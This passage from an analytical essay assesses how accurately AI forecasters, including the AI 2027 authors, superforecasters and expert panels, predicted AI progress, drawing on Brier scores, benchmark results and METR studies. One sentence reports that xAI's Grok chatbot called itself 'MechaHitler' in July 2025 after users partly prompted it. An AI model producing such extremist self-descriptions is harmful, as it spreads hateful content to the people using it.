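The AI Digest survey provides a small example. It asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65 percent for the ability to act without human control. The organisers decided that all three ratings had risen, so the median forecasts scored

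(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26.

That is slightly worse than guessing 50 percent every time. But in May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Without that question, the score would be 0.14, which is fairly good. With only three questions, the decision whether to count one of them can affect the score more than the forecasters' skill does.

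Telling two good forecasters apart takes many more questions than most people expect. Suppose their average Brier scores are 0.18 and 0.22, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.25. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.25/√n. By the usual convention, the gap of 0.04 is unlikely to be chance if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, so

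1.96 × 0.25/√n = 0.04, which gives n = 150.

Even a test with 150 questions would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 300 questions. With 15 questions, the gap would have to be about 0.13 to be distinguishable from luck.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a forecaster who is right 85 percent of the time may have chosen easy questions, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on questions they all answered. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes a full record of its own predictions, which for 2018 to 2025 has 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial hits. That score may be better than it looks, because the report's writers deliberately pick unusual events, such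 as the collapse of a particular acquisition.

### The authors' grading of AI 2027

The most detailed check on AI 2027 is the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 of the scenario's figures for 2025. The figures came without probabilities, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could not calculate a Brier score. They instead estimated how fast each quantity had moved as a percentage of the predicted pace, so 50 percent means it moved half as fast as predicted.

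For example, the leading company in AI 2027 reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after its release. By a simple count of months, that is about a third of the predicted pace.

Their overall figure was roughly 65 percent. They grouped the predictions into categories, such as revenue and computing power, and averaged the categories in several ways, getting results from 58 to 66 percent. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They trusted these higher figures less because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and their main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce.

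In AI 2027, AI begins to take over coding completely at the start of 2027, about 21 months after the story's publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves this step to late 2027. Superintelligence moves from around the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected the growth of computing power to slow. Allowing for this, their model put the start of the process in mid-2028 and its end in mid-2030.

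In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that newer data suggested a pace of about 75 percent. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Part of this increase may come from changes in which predictions were graded. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when SWE-bench scores fell well short, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. It therefore doesn't show how much AI progress had sped up since February.

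The authors also graded the scenario's descriptions, and most did well. In mid-2025, as AI 2027 had predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, and few people used them. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind it, but the authors estimated the real gap between companies at 0 to 2 months. The least accurate section so far is the one for mid-2026, in which the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. In August the authors wrote that this had apparently not happened.

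The authors graded themselves. In their favour, they published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and its result, and they used the lower overall figure when they could have argued for 75 or 84 percent. They had more room to be lenient with the qualitative predictions. AI 2027 predicted that chatbots in normal use would no longer misbehave as badly as in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The authors called this a potential counterexample but were unsure how much it should count, since users had partly prompted it.

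Outside assessments of AI 2027 are much less substantial. In the comments, a reader who had reviewed the scenario in November 2025 said he would have given it 75 to 80 percent, although he had not calculated a figure. Another complained that the authors had graded the race between companies without naming the leading company. Under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a commenter argued that nobody can grade claims about whether a model is aligned (has the goals its makers intended) until something goes wrong.

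### Software compared with hardware

If the AI Futures authors are detached from physical reality, their hardware predictions should have fallen further behind schedule than their software predictions. The February results allow a rough test of this.

| Prediction for 2025 | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | Digital | Behind: the best score was 74.5% |
| Length of coding task that AI can complete | Digital | 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' 2025 model; 66% of the pace in their published graph |
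| AI speeds up AI software research | Digital | Behind |
| Growth in computing power | Physical | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion | Economic | Slightly ahead: about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June | Economic | Behind: it took until October |

The physical predictions did better than the digital ones, the opposite of what we would expect if Hotz's charge were true. The average pace also rises when the seven predictions about computing power get more weight.

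The clearest failure among the digital predictions was on SWE-bench. The prediction required the best score to rise by 13 percentage points, from 72 to 85 percent, but it rose by only 2.5. Scores may have been nearing the highest achievable, however, because Epoch AI found that all the models it had tried had together solved only 87 percent of the problems. At the end of 2025, the best score was still below the prediction, at 80.9 percent.

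The result for coding tasks depends on whether we grade the graph the authors published or what their model implied. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the longest tasks AI can complete at least 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The authors' graph predicted how this length would grow, but an error made it rise faster than their model implied. The 66 percent figure is the right one for judging what they published. The other figure is fairer to the model, but readers in 2025 didn't have the corrected curve.

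In the AI Digest survey, the forecasters' individual mistakes were also mainly about software. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst relative to other forecasters on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. Jonas Vollmer, a colleague who signed neither scenario, did worst on SWE-bench. All three had expected faster progress.

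The survey's respondents as a whole made their largest economic error in the other direction, by underestimating revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure for the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. They were overconfident about revenue, where 58 percent of the ranges contained the result, compared with 87 percent on SWE-bench.

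These predictions were not a difficult test of physical judgement. Chips and datacentres take a long time to order and build, so companies had presumably already arranged much of the computing power they would have by the end of 2025, and a forecaster could learn a good deal from their announcements. The size of the largest training run is also uncertain, since companies keep it secret. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that nobody had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Their post gives no results for electricity supply, robots, mines or the time needed to build a factory.

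### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo (2021) made one relevant prediction about factories in *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026 written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT launched. He wrote what seemed plausible for each year and used it as the starting point for the next. He thought most stories about the future instead start from an ending and work backwards.

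The result has impressed many readers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right" and then lists some exceptions. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also co-wrote AI 2027.

A reader of the LessWrong forum assessed the essay more systematically in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), covering everything in it that could reasonably count as a prediction for 2022 to 2024.

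| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The totals here correct a slip in the original, which gives 8 and 6 in the last two columns.)

The reader also rated how difficult each prediction was in 2021, from 1 for something already widely known to 5 for something no trend pointed to. Every wrong prediction scored at least 3, so Kokotajlo got nothing wrong that experts agreed on at the time. One of the best predictions was that the largest training run up to 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. A commenter pointed to Grok-2, a 2024 model trained with about 3 × 10^25 operations.

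The reader spent about an hour on this grading and relied mostly on intuition. The reader also changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, so the grading was not fully independent of the AI Futures Project. Some of the predictions were vague, such as "the hype is building". The essay predicted that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, and the reader listed this among its most impressive predictions. The following year, Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk went through the essay with Kokotajlo and treated the same prediction as a partial miss because companies had trained some bigger models. Both judgements are defensible, since the essay did not define "substantially".

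Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called the predictions in Kokotajlo's essay "frighteningly accurate". The essay described AI systems that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of AIs that check one another's work. Both became common by 2025. Collier and Kokotajlo agreed that he had been wrong about propaganda. He had expected AI to help split the internet into political camps, each with its own technology. He had also expected AI agents to develop from language models trained on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research.

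Kokotajlo also wrongly predicted that by 2024 the industry would have had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories), easing the chip shortage. The LessWrong reader, citing Wikipedia, counted seven new plants between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips suitable for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier said the shortage had become worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies would build the plants.

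Kokotajlo overestimated how quickly manufacturers could build plants, and this error is the best evidence for Hotz's charge in the authors' record. But he predicted the amount of computing power in a large training run three years in advance, to within a factor of two.

Collier asked Kokotajlo about the general charge that people with short AI timelines underestimate how long physical work takes. He called this "a myth" and said he had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, but there were already billions. Collier replied that she had asked about physical things, not popularity. He answered that chip plants were only one example and that he had never predicted humanoid robots everywhere. He is right that one failed prediction doesn't establish a pattern. But the number of chatbot users doesn't rebut the charge, because people use chatbots on phones and computers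 they already own.

There are other reasons to discount the essay's success a little. People went back to it because it had turned out well, and nobody has graded most other AI predictions from 2021. Kokotajlo himself said he got "kind of lucky" with the exact years. Some events also came earlier than he had predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not 2024, and an AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, not 2025.

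### Results in forecasting contests

Of the AI Futures Project staff who took the AI Digest survey under their own names, Vollmer came 10th of 413 participants, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo's rank understates how well he did, because he answered before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and people who answered later had seen its results. Among the 138 who answered before the announcement, he came 8th.

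If the places had been random, three particular people would all have finished in the top tenth about 1 time in 1,000. But that calculation treats their results as independent, and colleagues who discuss AI every day will tend to be right or wrong together. The survey also had only 11 questions, of which the organisers resolved 10. Five were about benchmark scores, which tend to rise together. The results are evidence that this group is good at forecasting AI a year ahead, but they don't show that the person in 10th place is a better forecaster than the person in 41st.

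Ryan Greenblatt, who signed AI 2040, did even better, finishing second, according to Mowshowitz, the blogger who admires the team's record. Epoch AI's write-up lists Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, in third place and Peter Wildeford, a leading forecaster, in 14th, but neither it nor the AI Futures Project's post names the runner-up. Readers can check Greenblatt's place on the organisers' public leaderboard.

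AI Digest recruited the other entrants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey therefore compares the AI Futures authors with other people who follow AI closely, not with plant managers or economists.

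It also gives no evidence that people with short timelines are better or worse forecasters. On the benchmark questions, those who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly lower on average than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Lifland also entered, but he stayed anonymous because he was choosing the scoring method and deciding the outcomes. His reputation comes mainly from other tournaments, and he ranked first and later second on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. An all-time leaderboard normally covers far more questions than a single survey, so a high rank on one is better evidence of general skill. It doesn't show how well he forecasts AI in particular or estimates how long things take to build.

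### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors have revised their forecasts several times since AI 2027 appeared. At publication, their model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the model had left things out. He now thinks his later date was closer to the truth.

The whole team moved its dates later during 2025, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, the AI Futures Project announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo had brought his date forward to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). One reason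 was a new version of METR's measurements of coding tasks. In August the team moved its dates slightly earlier again.

By then the team preferred to base its forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI lets programmers work twice as fast, this "uplift" is 2. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the doubling time is 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

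5 × log₂(19) = 21 months,

and counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. METR estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two figures unchanged, an uplift of 4 moves the date to September 2027, and 1.2 moves it to May 2029. Both dates are well before 2040, but they are 20 months apart, and the later one uses the top of METR's range.

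A forecaster who keeps an old date despite new evidence is making a mistake, though critics sometimes treat a changed date as an admission of failure. The AI Futures authors have moved their dates both earlier and later, which also counts in their favor. If someone's date for superhuman AI moved a year later every year, readers could predict the next change and correct for it. The authors' changes don't show such a pattern so far, although a few revisions in 18 months are not much to judge by.

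A forecaster who revises a forecast should still be scored on the old one. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance, then lowers it to 10 percent and later raises it to 25 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.06. If it does, they score 0.64, 0.81 and 0.56. A fair scorer averages the three scores, weighting each by how long the forecast stood, so good revisions help the forecaster and bad ones hurt.

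The size of the changes is a better criticism. Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months in a single quarter, partly because of a new way of measuring, so whether it falls in early or late 2028 is not very important.

In August the authors also clarified that their dates now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their published material implied the opposite. The change makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score. If governments restrict AI and a forecast date then passes, someone will have to decide whether the forecast was wrong or its condition was not met.

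### From benchmarks to factories

The AI Futures authors are good at forecasting AI over a year or two, but this is only limited evidence about the later parts of their scenarios, because accuracy usually falls the further ahead a forecast goes. In the LessWrong reader's grading, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was fully correct on 7 of 9 predictions for 2022 and on 7 of 16 for 2024. He told Collier that the essay's success should change her opinion of AI 2027 by "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". AI 2027 covers fewer years than the essay did, but he pointed out that it includes more technological changes, including the intelligence explosion.

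The LessWrong reader also had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and later results fit this. By August 2026, AI 2027's largest measured error was in predicting public attention to AI, and its story about the Chinese government had not come true. This weaker record on society is a problem for AI 2027's industrial explosion, which depends on governments waiving their normal rules.

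The overall pace is also a poor guide to robot production, because it comes from benchmarks, computing power and company finances. AI 2027 has factories making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about 45 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would happen around the start of 2031, and at 75 percent, in early 2030. Real production could fall much further behind the scenario, or catch up if AI turned out to be very good at designing factories.

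The results are more relevant to the intelligence explosion, since it depends mostly on software and computing power. But a high benchmark score doesn't show that AI can do research. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are tidy, with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A better test is how much AI speeds up AI research as a whole, because that speedup drives the explosion in AI 2027.

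AI 2027 predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February, progress was behind that schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario. Making programmers twice as productive would not be enough to reach the predicted speed, because researchers also have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Greenblatt's private estimate is an uplift of 1.7 for all AI research labour, not just coding.

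## Whether practical experience makes better AI forecasters

Hotz's charge assumes that people who build things also make better predictions. The main studies of AI forecasters don't test this directly, because they don't separate people who have run a factory from people who haven't. But they do compare specialists with generalists, and people who work on AI with outsiders, and these comparisons are useful indirect evidence.

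### When experience makes judgement reliable

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people whose work involved commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than well-informed outsiders. Style of thinking mattered more, and people who combined many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained events with one big theory.

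Tetlock later helped run the tournaments that produced the first superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters qualified through those tournaments and the rest through strong results on a public forecasting website, so their careers played no part in the selection. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters answering mostly geopolitical questions predicted outcomes 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

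In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for signs to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people whose quick decisions are often right, such as fire commanders. They also warned that a professional may have skilled intuition for some parts of a job but not others without noticing the difference, and that confidence is a poor guide to which parts those are.

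An engineer who solders chips to boards meets both conditions. The oven and the components behave much the same way each time, and a test soon shows whether a board works. At 20 boards a day, she sees 5,000 results in a 250-day working year, so the designer should listen if she thinks a new design will warp.

The engineer's intuition about how long a new factory will take is less reliable. Permits, deliveries and machine installation cause trouble at many sites, so there are patterns to learn, but the feedback is very slow. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about three and a half years to reach volume production. An engineer who worked on plants like that one after another for 35 years would see ten results. She would probably still notice a missing step in a schedule sooner than a philosopher would. To estimate the total time, she should look up how long other plants took, which the philosopher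 can also do.

Practitioners have had no chance to check their intuitions about superintelligence against results, because no superintelligence exists yet. AI 2027 also relies on untested intuitions about it, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition give no reason to prefer its forecasts to a practitioner's.

AI forecasting systems have no practical experience of the physical world, but in September 2026 one of them won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies says these systems lack the tacit knowledge that people get from living, but he now thinks judgement based on such knowledge matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. People often rely on that judgement because they have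 no time for analysis, whereas an AI can look up the base rate for almost every part of a question.

He has a stake in that conclusion, and he compares the contests to exhibition matches. Their questions also close within months and usually have plenty of written history behind them. One AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a Metaculus question, but that ability wouldn't give it the same advantage in predicting when the first factory of a new kind will be built.

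### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had answers by 2025.

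Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked about third from the bottom among 100 tournament participants. But the typical participant failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Such rules do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that move slowly, which were the subject of many of the questions.

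The similar averages hide large differences between subjects.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% chance of the actual result | 21.4% | Higher than most expected |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than most expected |
| AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than most expected |
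| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On all four AI questions, the experts gave the actual result a probability 2 to 4 times as high as the superforecasters did. All four results came from the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so it is safer to treat them as little more than one result, which favours the experts' view of AI by perhaps 3 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the four factors would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the questions were independent.

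The experts did worse than the superforecasters on the hydrogen and carbon-capture questions, which are about physical infrastructure. They expected 60 times as much carbon capture as there was, while the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

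This partly supports Hotz, because intelligent people overestimated how fast industry would build new equipment, as Kokotajlo did with chip plants. But those who knew most about the equipment made the bigger mistake, which counts against the idea that closeness to the work corrects it. One possible explanation is that people choose to work on hydrogen because they are hopeful about it. The evidence also covers only two questions, and the experts had not necessarily built a plant.

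An older analysis found a similar split between software and other measures. Open Philanthropy, the funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, published one employee's study of AI questions from a prize tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The employee said nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. More recent forecasts of AI companies' revenue have mostly been too low, so the economic part of the pattern hasn't lasted.

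The tournament also asked about dangers up to 2100, and the Institute found that the people with the best short-term scores didn't agree about them. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. So a good short-term record, including that of the AI Futures authors, doesn't show who is right about the distant future. Another test will come in 2030, because participants also predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

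### The expert panel

In June 2025, the Institute started a longer study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public. Participants in the first three surveys spent a median of 44 minutes on each.

The fourth survey, at the end of 2025, asked for the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem (7 percent), and together they had solved three.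 GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than that combined total. The experts' forecasts were far too low by the rules of the question, but AI had improved less than the jump from 7 to 33 percent suggests.

The same survey included a question about physical construction. The world had 36 gigawatts of capacity in very large datacentres in 2024, and the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. The experts' figure implies growth of 17 percent a year and is within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. The three forecasts are close, which suggests that expertise makes little difference when there is a good public estimate.

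Superforecasters were no longer more cautious than experts in the eighth survey, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it arrives before 2100. It defines AGI as an affordable AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. For an AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time at programming tasks that take an expert eight hours, superforecasters gave 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

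All of them underestimated near-term progress. When the survey began, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, by METR's measure, took people 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

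A critic argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) that the "slow progress" scenario for 2030 in the panel's first surveys already described something close to AGI, so people who expected much less had no suitable option. The question also asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which isn't the same as the chance that the scenario happens. Someone certain of slow progress might answer 70 percent because they expect the other 30 percent of the panel to choose a different scenario. The Institute revised its report on the surveys after titotal and others pointed out the error, according to the comments under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

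In a related survey, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect economic growth. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that moderate AI progress added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to their forecasts of annual growth. Even with rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4 percent a year, and Klement, who writes about investment, suspects them of promoting their own business. AI 2040 projects growth of about 70 percent a year in the 2030s, after the period the survey covers.

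The surveys include many kinds of expert, but not people with the practical experience Hotz has in mind. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey about the effects of automating AI research, compared eight specialists in forecasting AI with ten superforecasters. Adding ten people who had run chip or robot plants would be cheap and would show whether their answers differ.

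### Todd's review of 18 months

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes the broadest claim about who has been right. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compares forecasts made since early 2025 with events up to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He says company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but "only a little".

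| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours reached in spring 2026 |
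| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(Todd's 53 percent for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the Institute's 33 percent. On a set of 15 problems, the difference is three problems.)

Todd has a stake in the answer, because if nearly everyone underestimated AI, he looks better than they do. In March 2025, he published an article arguing that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he belonged to the panel he compares himself with. In his favour, he reports his own failures. He put the chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, which he calls "woefully off", and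 his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be much too high.

Entrants in the AI Digest survey, most of whom followed AI closely, did better than the expert panel on FrontierMath, one of his main examples. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and Epoch AI gives the result as 40.7. Most members of the expert panel answered more than half a year later and expected less than that even by the end of 2026. On FrontierMath, keeping up with AI seems to have helped forecasters more than eminence did. The AI Digest entrants were less accurate on Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, where they expected 62 percent and the result was 82.

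Working on AI hasn't always led to accurate forecasts either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, although mathematicians may need years to validate it. Researchers' earlier forecasts were better. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander checked the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, which covered 352 researchers and 32 milestones, and judged the researchers' overall expectations of progress to have been about right.

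Todd suggests that readers would have done pretty well to interpret "six months" in a company leader's forecast as six to 18 months, which means a predicted advance could take up to three times as long as the leader said. An error of a year hardly matters to someone asking whether AI is improving quickly, but if the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, five years could become 15.

Other records show that Todd's phrase "only a little" is too generous to leaders' worst forecasts. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within six months. Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, predicted in April that AI employees with their own company accounts would begin to appear in large firms within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) counts both predictions as failures. AI Forecast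 Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has so far settled five predictions by well-known people and marked four as missed, including Amodei's. The Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme, so its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general.

Leaders of AI companies have an advantage in forecasting because they see their companies' models months before anyone else, but they also have a motive to exaggerate. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a forum copy of Todd's 2025 article, complained that overhyping is practically these leaders' job, and that nobody takes tobacco executives seriously on the safety of tobacco. Neither the inside information nor the motive has much to do with experience building physical things.

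Nearly all of Todd's questions are about software, mathematics or revenue, where the critics' physical objections hardly apply. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. People can therefore underestimate future AI capabilities and still be right about how slowly the economy changes.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

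Jim was relying on his own impressions when he told Patel that AI at work wasn't what Patel described. METR has tested how accurate such impressions are. In early 2025, it had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the programmer could use AI.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent. After finishing, they thought it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

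The developers in METR's study met much of Kahneman and Klein's standard, since they knew the code well and had just done the work. But they did each task only one way, with AI or without it, so their experience gave them no feedback on how much AI changed their speed. METR measured that by assigning tasks to the two conditions at random and timing them. Hotz's memory of why his hardware was late has a similar weakness, since he can't know how much sooner a better engineer would have shipped it.

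METR also asked economists and machine-learning specialists, who predicted time savings of 39 and 38 percent. The programmers' forecast was also wrong, but it was closer to the actual result, so their experience may have helped a little.

The trial covered only 16 people working on code they knew extremely well, with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general. METR began a follow-up later that year with more programmers and newer tools. In the results, published in February 2026, programmers from the original trial completed tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to work without AI or didn't submit the tasks on which they most wanted to use it.

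That makes the follow-up a poor test of whether programmers' impressions have become more accurate, but it does show how quickly a practitioner's experience of AI can go out of date. A programmer who tried an AI tool in early 2025, found it useless and never went back would have real experience that no longer applied a year later.

### The records of builders and critics

Elon Musk has run car and rocket factories, so he has more of the experience Hotz values than almost anyone. Marcus recalls in *Promises are cheap* that Musk promised in 2019 to have a million robotaxis in 2020, and later moved the date to 2026. Musk also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed. A promise to investors isn't the same as a private estimate, but experience running factories doesn't prevent someone from publishing dates that are much too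 early.

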